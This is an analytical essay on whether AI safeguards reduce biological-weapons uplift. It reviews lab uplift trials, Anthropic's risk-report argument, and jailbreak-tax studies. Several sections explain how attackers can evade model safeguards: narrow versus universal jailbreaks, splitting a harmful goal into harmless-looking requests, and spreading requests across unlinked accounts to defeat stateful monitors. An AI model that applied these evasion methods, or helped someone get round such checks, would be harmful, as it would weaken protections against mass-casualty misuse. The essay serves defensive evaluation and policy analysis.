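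The study found signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the model group finished about six days sooner on average. The model group also got further through the work at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis afterwards, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. The models most likely helped modestly, but they may not have helped at all.

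| Trial | Task | *S*₀, internet only | *S*₁, unguarded model | *S*g, guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 | Written attack plan | 25% | 42% | Not reported |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Written attack plan | 25% | 63% | Not reported |
| Zhang and colleagues | Biology benchmarks | About 5% | Not tested | Just over 17% |
| Hong and colleagues | Three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% (classifiers off) | Not tested |

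None of these trials has all three scores, and scores from other rows cannot fill the gaps because the tasks are too different.

Claude Opus 4 was available in all of these trials, yet the apparent uplift was large on written tasks and small or absent in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks overstate the models' usefulness because experts write the questions in precise technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Participants averaged 23 prompts a day, but those who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and 40% never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

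One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, noted that such trials measure a model's ability and its users' skill together. An attacker with months to practise might get more out of the same model than participants who had a four-hour introduction. Participants also could not ask anyone for help or study the tasks at home. However, Active Site made the work easier by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some of the tasks, and not requiring participants to join them into one continuous project. METR concluded that nobody yet knows whether these trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

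Uplift trials are slow. Four new frontier models came out while this one was running, and it took four people more than a year of work and cost $1.9 million. Most of that cost is fixed, though, and adding another model for participants to use is fairly simple. Adding a guarded version of a model should be too, although a larger trial would be needed to detect the difference between the guarded and unguarded versions.

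The result changed some minds about the danger. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without models and 27% with them. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%.

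Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether from an accident or an attack, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They gave a median of 0.7% when asked to imagine a future trial in which 25% succeeded with models and 5% without. These are only opinions, but they suggest that fivefold uplift in a laboratory trial would not mean five times the risk of a catastrophe.

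### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people cannot fully put into words, such as recognising by eye that cells are unhealthy. If novices fail mainly because they lack it, a chatbot can give them little real uplift, and a broken safeguard adds little danger. If they fail mainly because of bad advice, uplift should grow as models improve, and safeguards will have more of it to remove.

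In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ouagrham-Gormley uses the history of weapons programmes to argue that tacit knowledge matters. In one Soviet case, a production plant received detailed instructions and samples from the institute that had designed a weapon, but could not make it work until scientists from the institute came to help in person. Adapting the process to the new site took three more years. The plant's staff were professionals with state backing, so one might expect a novice with a chatbot to do far worse.

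Ouagrham-Gormley also objects to treating tacit knowledge as a collection of laboratory tips that someone could write down. Some of it is held by people who don't realise they have it, some exists only within a team, and some depends on how an organisation runs its work. A written answer from an AI model conveys none of this directly. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* likewise emphasises muscle memory and hands-on mentorship, which current AI training largely misses.

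The Soviet example is strong evidence that instructions alone can be insufficient, but weaker evidence about AI. The plant had a fixed document, whereas a chatbot can answer follow-up questions and look at photographs of a failed experiment. The plant was also an industrial operation, and a small group might face different obstacles. Ouagrham-Gormley replies that a novice can't tell when troubleshooting advice is wrong, and the Active Site trial lends that view some support.

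Others think the barrier is already falling. An interview with Richard Moulange on 80,000 Hours, a podcast and careers organisation, has a section called "The end of the 'tacit knowledge' barrier". Models do very well on written tests of laboratory troubleshooting. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 48.3% on one virology test, against 22.1% for human experts, according to Anthropic's Risk Report. However, a written test can only cover know-how that people can write down, and sceptics argue that much laboratory know-how can't be written down.

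The results of the Active Site trial partly support each side. Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find growing cells hard, because people usually learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet group succeeded without a mentor or a chatbot. People can evidently learn some supposedly tacit skills from videos and practice. The other core tasks were much harder than expected, which at first looked like evidence that novices lacked the necessary manual skill.

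A later reanalysis complicates that explanation. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report that researchers from SecureBio and RAND, a policy research organisation, reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, focusing on a DNA assembly task. Before starting at the bench, participants had to choose suitable pieces from a supplied set, a problem that a computer can solve and a model should be able to help with.

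The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 completed the task, which implied a success rate at the bench of 21%. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and, according to the notebooks, often used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 people were using both the right pieces and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41%.

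In the transcripts, the models frequently gave incorrect advice. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable approach and succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. This estimate is optimistic, because the people who chose correctly were probably already more capable, and even then most of the 60 would have failed. Bad advice and a lack of practical skill both seem to have mattered, and the reanalysis cannot fully separate their effects.

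Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and cope better with badly written questions. The 2025 trial is therefore a poor guide to what current models can do for novices. But the reanalysis included no new lab work, so it does not show how much more novices would achieve with the newer models. Before the reanalysis, Parry and colleagues' forecasters had expected only 7% of a group using models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat of the trial, rising to 11% by 2030. Because the newer models give better advice, those forecasts may be too low.

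Good advice could help people with laboratory training more than it would help novices, because they already have more of the tacit knowledge and are better able to notice a bad answer. The Active Site trial did not include such people. METR considers trials with teams of experts essential but substantially harder to run, partly because experts are difficult to recruit and success at novel research is harder to define than success at an established task.

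## Does dangerous help have to be sustained and complete?

No trial has measured how much uplift safeguards remove from today's models, so companies have to argue from jailbreak resistance to reduced uplift. The fullest version of the argument is in the Risk Report that Anthropic published in February 2026. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Making a biological weapon is complex and takes months.
2. Someone without expertise would need substantial guidance throughout, meaning dozens of answers over weeks or months.
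3. To get that many answers from a guarded model, the person needs a universal jailbreak that leaves the model's abilities largely intact. Anthropic calls such a jailbreak "highly effective".
4. Such jailbreaks are rare, and Anthropic can fix the ones it learns about.
5. The models therefore add little to the risk of a catastrophe.

Jailbreak resistance figures relate almost entirely to step 4. If step 2 or step 3 is wrong, a company could publish excellent figures while attackers still get the help they need.

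In February Anthropic rated the risk "very low but not negligible". The blogger thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, that Anthropic had since changed this rating to "low". Neither rating comes with a number, so it is hard to say how big the change was.

Anthropic also listed the ways in which an attacker might get help from its models, and judged how likely each one was.

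| Threat variant | Anthropic's judgement, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. The attacker uses a universal jailbreak that anyone can find online | The most likely variant, but such jailbreaks are rare |
| 2. The attacker discovers a private universal jailbreak | Plausible, but extensive red-teaming finds few, and most of them seem to weaken the model's answers |
| 3. The attacker gets a private universal jailbreak from someone else | Unlikely, because the seller would have to keep it from Anthropic and the buyer would risk detection |
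| 4. The attacker misuses an account that is exempt from the classifier guards | Unlikely, "though not implausible" |
| 5. The attacker steals the model's weights | Very hard for most attackers |
| 6. The attacker uses an unguarded copy that someone else stole and shared | Unlikely |
| 7. Redacted | Redacted |
| 8. The attacker gets significant uplift some other way, for example through harmless-looking questions | Unlikely, because the design of the guards limits this |

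The first six variants all give the attacker lasting access to the model. A narrow jailbreak that gets one important answer is not among them, unless it is the redacted variant. Such a jailbreak could fall under variant 8, but Anthropic's reason for calling that variant unlikely mainly concerns harmless-looking questions.

Anthropic has also become a little less confident. In the first version of the list, from May 2025, it thought an attacker was unlikely to find a private universal jailbreak. By February 2026, it called this plausible.

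### How long the help has to last

A weapons project does not necessarily need sustained help from a model, even though few people dispute that the project would take months. Someone could spend an afternoon with a model and then work alone for months.

Anthropic acknowledges that a non-expert might be able to build a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further assistance, and wrote that it was not in a position to have a confident view. It expects that a person with months to spend is far more likely to benefit from repeated advice than from a single exchange. That is probably true, but brief help could still be enough to make someone dangerous, even if sustained help is better.

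Anthropic's planning trial gives some support to both sides. Participants had only two days, so a model can evidently improve a plan a great deal in a short time. But every plan still contained critical failures, which someone following it without further advice would presumably run into.

The better argument that help must be sustained is that many problems appear only once the work has started, so a novice can't ask about them in advance. Participants in the Active Site trial kept going back to the models, but this is weak evidence that they needed to, since the heaviest users were no better at growing cells.

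Step 2 is a central premise of the public argument, but outsiders cannot check much of its basis because it rests on unpublished expert judgement. Anthropic developed its threat models with Deloitte, SecureBio and an expert workshop that the Frontier Model Forum organised, but wrote in 2025 that the details were "internal only". It has a good reason to keep them secret, because a detailed account of how someone might build a weapon could help an attacker.

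The premise also determines what Anthropic tries to prevent. In 2025 it "provisionally excluded" from its main analysis threats that don't involve weeks or months of interaction. The scope of its stronger protections likewise leaves out non-universal jailbreaks and single, commonly available facts. Leaving out those facts is easy to justify because anyone can look them up, but leaving out non-universal jailbreaks is riskier because someone might use a narrow jailbreak to get information that is hard to find elsewhere.

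Even if an attacker needs dozens of answers, they may not need a single jailbreak that works for all of them. They could use several narrow ones, and the guard may let some questions through because they look harmless. The distinction between a universal jailbreak and a collection of narrow ones is also not always clear. In Anthropic's public challenge with eight chemical weapons questions, the four people who finished had each found a strategy that worked on seven questions, but still needed at least three hours of active effort to answer the last.

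At three hours per answer, 40 answers would take 120 hours, or about three weeks of full-time work. That would put off many people, but Anthropic assumes that an attacker has months to spend. However, those four were by far the most successful testers, and they had feedback from the grader that a real attacker would lack. Anthropic might also close a real attacker's account. Collecting answers one at a time is therefore probably much harder than using a ready-made universal jailbreak, though not clearly impossible.

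### One answer at the right step

The more serious objection is that some attackers may not need dozens of answers. thezvi agreed that repeated help probably raises the risk more than a single exchange, but thought one exchange could still provide substantial uplift. An attacker might be stuck on only one or a few problems, and one good answer could solve them.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a project has five essential, independent steps. A person has a 90% chance of managing each of four steps and a 10% chance of managing the fifth, so the overall chance of success is

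0.9⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 6.6%.

If one answer from a model raises the weak step to 50%, the overall chance rises to

0.9⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 33%.

A jailbreak test with one question for each of the five steps would record one question answered. That is not a universal jailbreak by the usual definitions, and it might not appear in the published result, even though the person is now five times as likely to succeed.

Someone with a 90% chance at only two of the steps and a 10% chance at the other three has a 0.08% chance of succeeding overall. The same answer raises that to 0.4%, again a fivefold increase, but the person will still almost certainly fail.

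| Person | Chance without help | After one answer | After an answer for every weak step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weak step | 6.6% | 33% | 33% |
| Three weak steps | 0.08% | 0.4% | 10% |

Anthropic's argument fits the person with three weak steps quite well, because that person needs help with all of them to have a realistic chance, but it does not fit the person with only one. In this example, one answer adds 26 percentage points to the chance of the person with one weak step and about a third of a point to the chance of the person with three. Giving it to one person with one weak step therefore adds as much risk as giving it to about 80 people with three. Most people who might want to misuse a model are probably novices with several weak steps, but nobody knows whether they outnumber the nearly capable ones by 10 to 1 or by 1,000 to 1.

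In real projects, the steps are not independent, and an answer helps only if a lack of information is holding the person back. Someone who can't keep cells alive may gain little from a correct explanation of how to do it.

Still, such bottlenecks do occur. Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis of the Active Site trial found that choosing the wrong pieces held many people back on the DNA assembly task. But many of them probably didn't realise that their choice of pieces was the problem, so they wouldn't have known which question to ask. This is another reason to think novices benefit from sustained help, since they may have to describe a series of failures before anyone can identify the cause.

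Trained people are more likely to know what they are missing. Anthropic's argument about sustained help concerns people with basic technical backgrounds trying to make known weapons. In February, Anthropic relied mainly on its models' limited abilities to address the risk from expert-backed teams trying to create new weapons, and it had not extended its safeguards to cover everything such a team might ask. By June, it thought the unguarded version of its newest model, Mythos 5, could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. It still judged that the model fell short of its threshold for new weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. As models become more useful to experts, an argument about people with basic technical backgrounds covers less of the risk.

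In February's expert testing, Claude Opus 4.6 showed poor strategic judgement, including difficulty telling high-value ideas from implausible ones. But thezvi argued that an attacker may not need strategy, and may lack only a particular piece of technical knowledge. A short conversation might still help such an attacker. This argument seems right for experts, who can supply the judgement themselves, and weaker for novices.

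Anthropic has a fallback argument in case short interactions do provide significant uplift. It designed its classifier guards to block every use of concern, including requests that need only brief guidance, and it says many jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. It admits it is less confident in its safeguards in this case.

The first part of the fallback is reasonable. A guard that examines each exchange can block a dangerous question whether it is the attacker's first or fortieth. A broad guard protects more, because it also stops ordinary questions near a dangerous subject. The guard on Claude Fable 5 was very broad at launch, although Anthropic later rewrote its rules to allow more benign uses. Figures for universal jailbreaks would probably not capture how much a guard's breadth affects someone with a single question.

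However, those figures are also a poor measure of how often a single dangerous question gets through. The public challenge produced four successes if an attacker needs all eight answers, but at least 339 if one answer is enough, because that many people got past the guard on the first question. The questions were about chemistry and the guard was an early one, so neither number describes current biological safeguards, but the gap shows how much the number of successes depends on the choice of threat model.

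The discovery rates that Cunningham and colleagues published do not fill this gap, because they leave out every attack that answered between one and five of the eight questions. Anthropic probably has data on these attacks, because it also pays bounties for non-universal jailbreaks. It could publish how many attacks answered one question, how many answered two, and so on, without revealing the questions or the methods. These counts would make the fallback much easier to assess, though they would not show which answers matter most to an attacker.

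### How rare universal jailbreaks are

Anthropic's evidence for step 4 was fairly good in February 2026. It knew of no public universal jailbreak since it introduced the stronger guards in May 2025, although it had forecast that one would be available on up to one day in five. More than 100 people took part in its bounty each month, and by then the bounty paid up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Bounty participants and outside red-teamers had found some private jailbreaks, and Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent.

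The fixes took longer than Anthropic had hoped, though. In 2025 it expected to deal with many vulnerabilities in 1 to 10 days. The February report does not say how long the fixes took, so it is hard to tell how long a determined attacker could have used one of these jailbreaks.

The evidence is also much better for public jailbreaks than for private ones. Anthropic pays contractors to watch forums and black markets, and they had found no universal jailbreaks there. Anthropic acknowledged that this could mean there were none or that the contractors had failed to get into the right places. In 2025 it had also planned to search past conversations for jailbreaks in use, but by February it had given this less priority because it had not found the results actionable enough. Its evidence therefore comes mainly from people who report their jailbreaks or discuss them where an investigator might look,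 so an attacker who does neither could easily go unnoticed.

Rarity also depends on the effort and tools available to the people searching. thezvi concluded from the August report that the UK AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the best human submissions to its biological bounties, using eight questions on each of three generations of production guards. The automated system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

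The comparison scored each question separately, so a system could win on all eight by using a different attack for each, and this result does not show that universal jailbreaks have become common. Anthropic also has computing power and knowledge of its own guards that most attackers lack, and it can use the results to fix weaknesses before anyone else finds them. But an attacker who needs help with only one step doesn't need a universal jailbreak, and for that threat the result is worrying. It suggests that the best human submissions understate what someone with good automated tools could extract.

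### Whether jailbroken answers are worse

Anthropic's argument repeatedly relies on the claim that jailbreaks make a model less capable. Anthropic gives this as one reason to think few jailbreaks are highly effective, to worry less about private ones, and to expect some protection even if short interactions are enough to provide dangerous help.

Measuring the loss is difficult, because few people can judge whether an answer about weapons is correct. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by making models refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology. They then jailbroke the models and checked the answers against known solutions. They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of a model's normal accuracy that it loses when jailbroken:

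jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy.

The calculation leaves out refusals, so it measures only the quality of the answers an attacker gets. Nikolić and colleagues tried eight kinds of attack, mostly on versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The worst attack reduced the model's accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%, while others barely reduced it. Larger models did not generally lose less accuracy. Attacks that succeeded more often did not consistently produce better or worse answers, so a jailbreak's success rate is a poor predictor of the quality of the answers it gets.

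Cunningham and colleagues found that jailbreaks sharply reduced a stronger model's performance. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a difficult science test, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The test has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%, only slightly below the model's score under the first attack. They did not find this very reassuring, because the difference between the two attacks suggested to them that attackers could probably develop others that reduced performance less.

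Anthropic's 2025 challenge seems to show a smaller loss. Across the eight questions, jailbroken answers that passed contained about 69% as many of the expected details as answers from an unguarded model. On one question, they contained slightly more than the unguarded model's answers. But testers usually moved on once they passed, so these scores partly reflect when people stopped trying and do not show the best answers the jailbreaks could have obtained.

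The most direct evidence comes from a small trial that Anthropic published in 2025. It divided 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, but no experience in biology, into three equal groups and gave them up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring a virus. The first group had only internet search, the second had an unguarded model, and the third had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak to it. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both of the others. The jailbreak group's results did not differ to a statistically significant degree from those of the group with only internet search.

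This trial comes much closer to measuring uplift than a test score does, and it suggests that an attacker can get past a safeguard and still gain little. But with eight people per group, the trial could reliably detect only very large differences, of around one and a half standard deviations, so the jailbreak could have given a useful amount of help without the trial detecting it. The third group also had technical problems at first, so Anthropic gave them an extra day. Anthropic cautioned against assuming that other jailbreaks would do as much damage.

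Newer models seem to lose much less capability when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice science questions, most of them about biology. They tried ten ways of phrasing each question and used the best result, since a determined attacker would also look for the best phrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, when allowed to reason for as long as possible, lost 7.7%.

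This contradicts the earlier finding that more capable models do not lose less. The two studies used different attacks and models, so the earlier result may have been correct for the models of its time. More capable models probably lose less because many jailbreaks make a request harder to understand, and stronger models cope better with this.

A strong model may still be dangerous even if a jailbreak makes it much less capable. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 still did better on all five tests than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Anthropic keeps Sonnet 4.5 under its stronger protections, so by its own standards a model of that ability may be dangerous.

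The 7.7% average is less informative than it looks because most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current guards. Zhu and colleagues checked this separately with 25 harmful biology questions. Some of the more complicated attacks got past the guard at least half the time but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third, which fits Anthropic's claim that successful jailbreaks tend to degrade the answers. But one automated attack got past the guard 92% to 100% of the time on the three protected models and reduced their accuracy by less than 5%. Making it better at evading the guard did not make the answers worse.

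Even one exception matters a great deal, because a capable attacker would choose the best jailbreak available. Few novices could run an automated attack themselves, since it takes skill and probably many requests, which give a company a chance to notice. But Zhu and colleagues concluded that safety arguments for frontier models should not rely on jailbreaks making answers much worse. This removes one of the reasons Anthropic had used in its argument three months earlier.

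The study was limited to Claude models and harmless multiple-choice questions, and picking the right option is easier than writing accurate instructions from scratch. A model that knew nothing would also get some answers right by guessing, so the percentages somewhat understate how much ability the models lost. In a preliminary test, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of an unguarded version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40% on a longer biology task that it had to carry out on its own.

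Small losses of accuracy could also add up over a long project. If a project needs 20 correct answers and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, all 20 will be right about 36% of the time. A 7.7% loss cuts that to about 7%, and a 2% loss, the figure for the automated attack on Opus 4.6, cuts it to about 24%. This assumes nobody catches the mistakes, which may be close to true for a novice, but an expert would catch some.

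The same losses matter little to an attacker who needs only one answer. A 7.7% loss lowers the chance that the answer is right from 95% to about 88%. Zhu and colleagues also found that jailbreaks did the most damage on questions that require reasoning and, in the strongest models, almost none on questions that mainly require recalling facts. Someone with a single gap in their knowledge is likely to be asking for a fact. The lower quality of jailbroken answers is therefore a reasonable, though weakening, argument that jailbreaks give limited help with long projects, but it offers little reassurance if brief help turns out to be enough.

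## Harmless-looking requests spread over sessions and accounts

One way an attacker might get dangerous help without a jailbreak is to split a request into many harmless-looking questions and combine the answers. The rarity of jailbreaks would matter little to an attacker who could do this. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its models were unlikely to give significant uplift this way. That may be right, but jailbreak resistance figures provide almost no evidence for it, and the evidence from other sources is mixed.

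### What one exchange can reveal

Most classifier guards judge a single exchange or a single conversation at a time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) formalizes the difference between direct attacks and split requests. In a direct attack, at least one message expresses the harmful goal by itself. With split requests, no single message has to, and the goal follows only from several messages taken together. A guard could therefore classify every message correctly and still miss the harmful goal.

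In a successful jailbreak, the model answers a request that its safeguards should have stopped. When an attacker splits a task into several requests, there may be no such mistake to find, because no exchange has to break a rule. The same question could come from a student, a vaccine researcher or an attacker, and the company wants its model to help the first two. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that better classification of the current request can't resolve this ambiguity.

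Red-teaming for jailbreaks therefore provides little evidence about split requests. Participants in Anthropic's bounty work on eight biology questions that the company chose because its safeguards would block them. The results show how hard it is to get forbidden questions answered, but not how far someone could get with questions that the safeguards allow.

### A benchmark for split requests

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built a test for this problem, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD). They thought existing tests were unsuitable for two reasons. An attacker doesn't need to split up a question that the model answers when asked directly, and gains nothing from a stronger model if a weak, freely available one can answer the question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in one leading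 misuse dataset, so that dataset couldn't measure whether anyone had got past their safeguards.

The team had a model write 4,800 candidate biology questions, all multiple choice. (That is the main text's figure, although the counts in an appendix add up to 7,500.) Three filters reduced the pool:

- 4,042 questions remained after the team required several strong models to agree on the answer.
- 1,227 of those remained after it required models with safety training to refuse them.
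- 50 remained after it required weak models to get them wrong at least four times out of five.

The last filter removed about 96% of the questions that the safety-trained models had refused, because a weak open-weight model could already pick the right answer. Refusing those questions therefore did little to reduce uplift.

A small open-weight model that could not answer the 50 questions reliably then played the attacker. Brown and colleagues defined misuse uplift as

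misuse uplift = accuracy with the strong model's help − accuracy of the weak model alone.

They tested several strong models in three ways: by asking the questions directly, by using jailbreaks, and by using split requests.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Most successful jailbreak | Split requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
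| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| OpenAI o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

GPT-5 was by far the hardest of these models to jailbreak. Judged by jailbreaks alone, it looks much safer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (18.7% against 46.7%), but the two models scored about the same under split requests. This is the clearest published example of a model that does much better on jailbreaks without doing better on another threat path. This may be partly because GPT-5 is more capable, so the answers it does give are more useful.

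The jump from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates the effect, though. A model gets no credit for a question it refuses, while guessing among four options gives the right answer about 25% of the time. The weak model scored close to 25% by itself, so GPT-5's help added roughly 26 percentage points, not 49. The 50.6% also has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, if the 50 questions are treated as a random sample of similar ones.

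Multiple-choice questions probably make split requests look more effective than they would be in a real project. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the harmless-looking parts, but partial information can be enough to rule out wrong options. A real project might need every part. If someone needed five particular answers, and each had an independent 48.3% chance of being given, the chance of getting them all would be about 2.6%. An attacker could try again with different questions, so the real chance would be higher, but this kind of benchmark can't measure how much higher.

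The answer key is another weakness. Brown and colleagues treated an answer as correct if DeepSeek V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 all chose it, so a mistake shared by all three models would count as a right answer. In a later test, a large version of Qwen3 matched the key on only 73% of the questions. That version may not have been the one used to set the key, but the result suggests that some of the agreed answers were unreliable.

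The same follow-up test shows that not every attacker would gain 26 points, because the gain depends on the model the attacker already has. The large Qwen3 model scored 73% with or without GPT-5's help. Qwen2.5-72B, another strong open-weight model, rose from 68% to 78%. Brown and colleagues spent less effort adapting the method to these models, so they may have underestimated the gains.

The benchmark also has no score for GPT-5 without safeguards, so it can't measure the share of uplift that the safeguards removed. It is also fairly old, since GPT-5 is the newest model in the table and neither of the Claude models had the classifier guards that Anthropic introduced with Opus 4. The result is good evidence that a model's resistance to jailbreaks can differ from its resistance to split requests, but weak evidence about how much help an attacker could get from a current model.

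### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic calls this kind of uplift unlikely because it designed its guards "to limit the effectiveness of these tactics". The February 2026 Risk Report gives no test result to support this.

The design could work, because a guard can block a topic without knowing the user's purpose. If it blocks every question in a sensitive area, an attacker gains nothing by making a question look harmless. The attacker must then reach the goal without asking about any blocked topic, which may be impossible for some projects. Anthropic describes its refusal lines as "quite broad". The BSD results give this argument some indirect support, since GPT-5 declined about half of the harmless-looking parts even though none of them stated the harmful goal.

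How well split requests work depends on how broadly the guard blocks queries, which changes over time. Fable 5 blocked nearly all biology queries at launch, which must have left very little room for split requests. The August update probably left more. A jailbreak test might not detect the difference, because questions about the most dangerous topics remained blocked.

Evidence from outside biology is less favourable to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes an Iranian user developing malware. Claude refused nine out of ten of the user's openly malicious requests, but its safeguards "performed less consistently" when the user broke the work into smaller sessions. A group in Yemen developing guided weapons also divided its work so that no one session revealed the full purpose.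 The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all.

Anthropic's safeguards are probably stronger in biology than they were in these areas, since it launched classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development only recently. The cases therefore show that split requests have worked against some of Claude's safeguards in real use, but not that they work against the biological ones. For biology, the public case for Anthropic's reply is still mostly an argument about design. The company could strengthen it by testing the biological safeguards with split versions of its own bounty questions and publishing only the totals.

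### Judging a user's whole history

Stateful monitoring is the obvious response to split requests. It assesses a user's history of requests together, so it can detect a purpose that no single request reveals.

Brown and colleagues compared this with judging requests one at a time. They measured how often a detector ranked a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5. A standard open-weight guard model scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on split requests. Training it on examples of the attacks raised those scores to 0.89 and 0.76, but split requests remained harder to detect.

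Their stateful version stores up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and has a model judge them together. This raised the small guard model's score on split requests only from 0.76 to 0.79. A larger model's score rose from 0.71 to 0.86, presumably because it was better at relating the requests to one another.

False alarms were still a serious problem. With the stateful detector set to catch at least 90% of the harmful cases, only 13% to 19% of its flags were correct. A detector that judged each request separately did much worse when harmful requests were rare. If one request in a thousand was harmful, about 0.3% of its flags were correct.

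On a real service, the proportion would probably be far worse, because attackers are so rare. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, of which 10 belong to people trying to make a biological weapon. Its monitor catches all 10 and wrongly flags just 0.1% of innocent accounts. The number of innocent accounts flagged is

(10,000,000 − 10) × 0.001 ≈ 10,000.

Only about one flagged account in a thousand is malicious. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million for half the flagged accounts to be malicious.

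The monitor is still useful because it reduces the search from 10 million accounts to about 10,000. At 15 minutes per account, reviewing them all would take 2,500 hours, or about 15 people working full-time for a month. A large AI company could afford that. Automatically banning every flagged account would be much harder to justify, because it would shut out a thousand innocent users for each attacker, and many of those users would probably be biologists. Reviewers might also struggle to tell the two groups apart, since a vaccine project and a weapons project can produce similar histories.

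### More than one account

Stateful monitoring works only if the company can tell which requests come from the same person. *TwinGate* (2026) describes spreading requests over sessions or identities as resetting the defender's memory. If an attacker spreads 30 revealing requests over 30 accounts, for example, each account's history contains just one of them, and the monitor can judge each request only by itself.

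A company can try to address this by looking for related activity across accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), a study by some of the researchers behind BSD, tested such a system on cyberattacks. The system gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other users. When a group has enough weak evidence, a language model examines the whole group. About 99% of traffic never reaches this slower stage.

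A standard monitor caught attacks spread over several accounts about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack. A new system detected these spread-out attacks about 30% earlier than standard monitors did. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same jailbreak on different accounts.

These results are encouraging, but the researchers used simulated traffic with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, whereas the example above had a million accounts for each attacker. The system's advantage narrowed as the amount of harmless traffic grew, so it might be small on a real service.

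Sun and colleagues identified a more basic limit. Suppose three accounts each ask for one piece of a harmful project. They might belong to three strangers who never meet, or to one person who combines the answers on a private computer. If the company's records are identical in both cases, any monitor that relies on those records must treat both cases the same way. It can either block the strangers along with the attacker or let the attacker through. A more intelligent monitor doesn't help, because the records don't show whether one person controls all three accounts.

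They also tested ten monitoring policies on software tasks. A policy could block at most 1% of innocent requests for the same pieces of work and at most 0.5% of unrelated requests. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many innocent requests.

The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different harmless traffic. In the earlier one, it was mostly ordinary coding and web tasks, so the attacker's requests had something distinctive in common. Sun and colleagues deliberately included innocent users who wanted exactly the same things as the attacker. Biology probably falls between the two, because thousands of people have good reasons to ask about general laboratory methods, but far fewer have good reasons to ask about the most dangerous topics.

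The pessimistic result also depends on two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can get accounts the company cannot link, but real attackers often leave traces in their payments or network connections. The second is that the company will tolerate very few false blocks, but Anthropic blocked far more than 1% of innocent biology requests when it launched Fable 5. A company willing to do that can stop many split requests without knowing who sent them.

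### Identity checks and stored records

If request records can't show who is combining the answers, the company needs other information. Sun and colleagues suggest reliably linking identities, making new ones harder to create, or controlling how people use the answers. A company can hardly control how people use a chatbot's written answers, so only the two identity measures remain.

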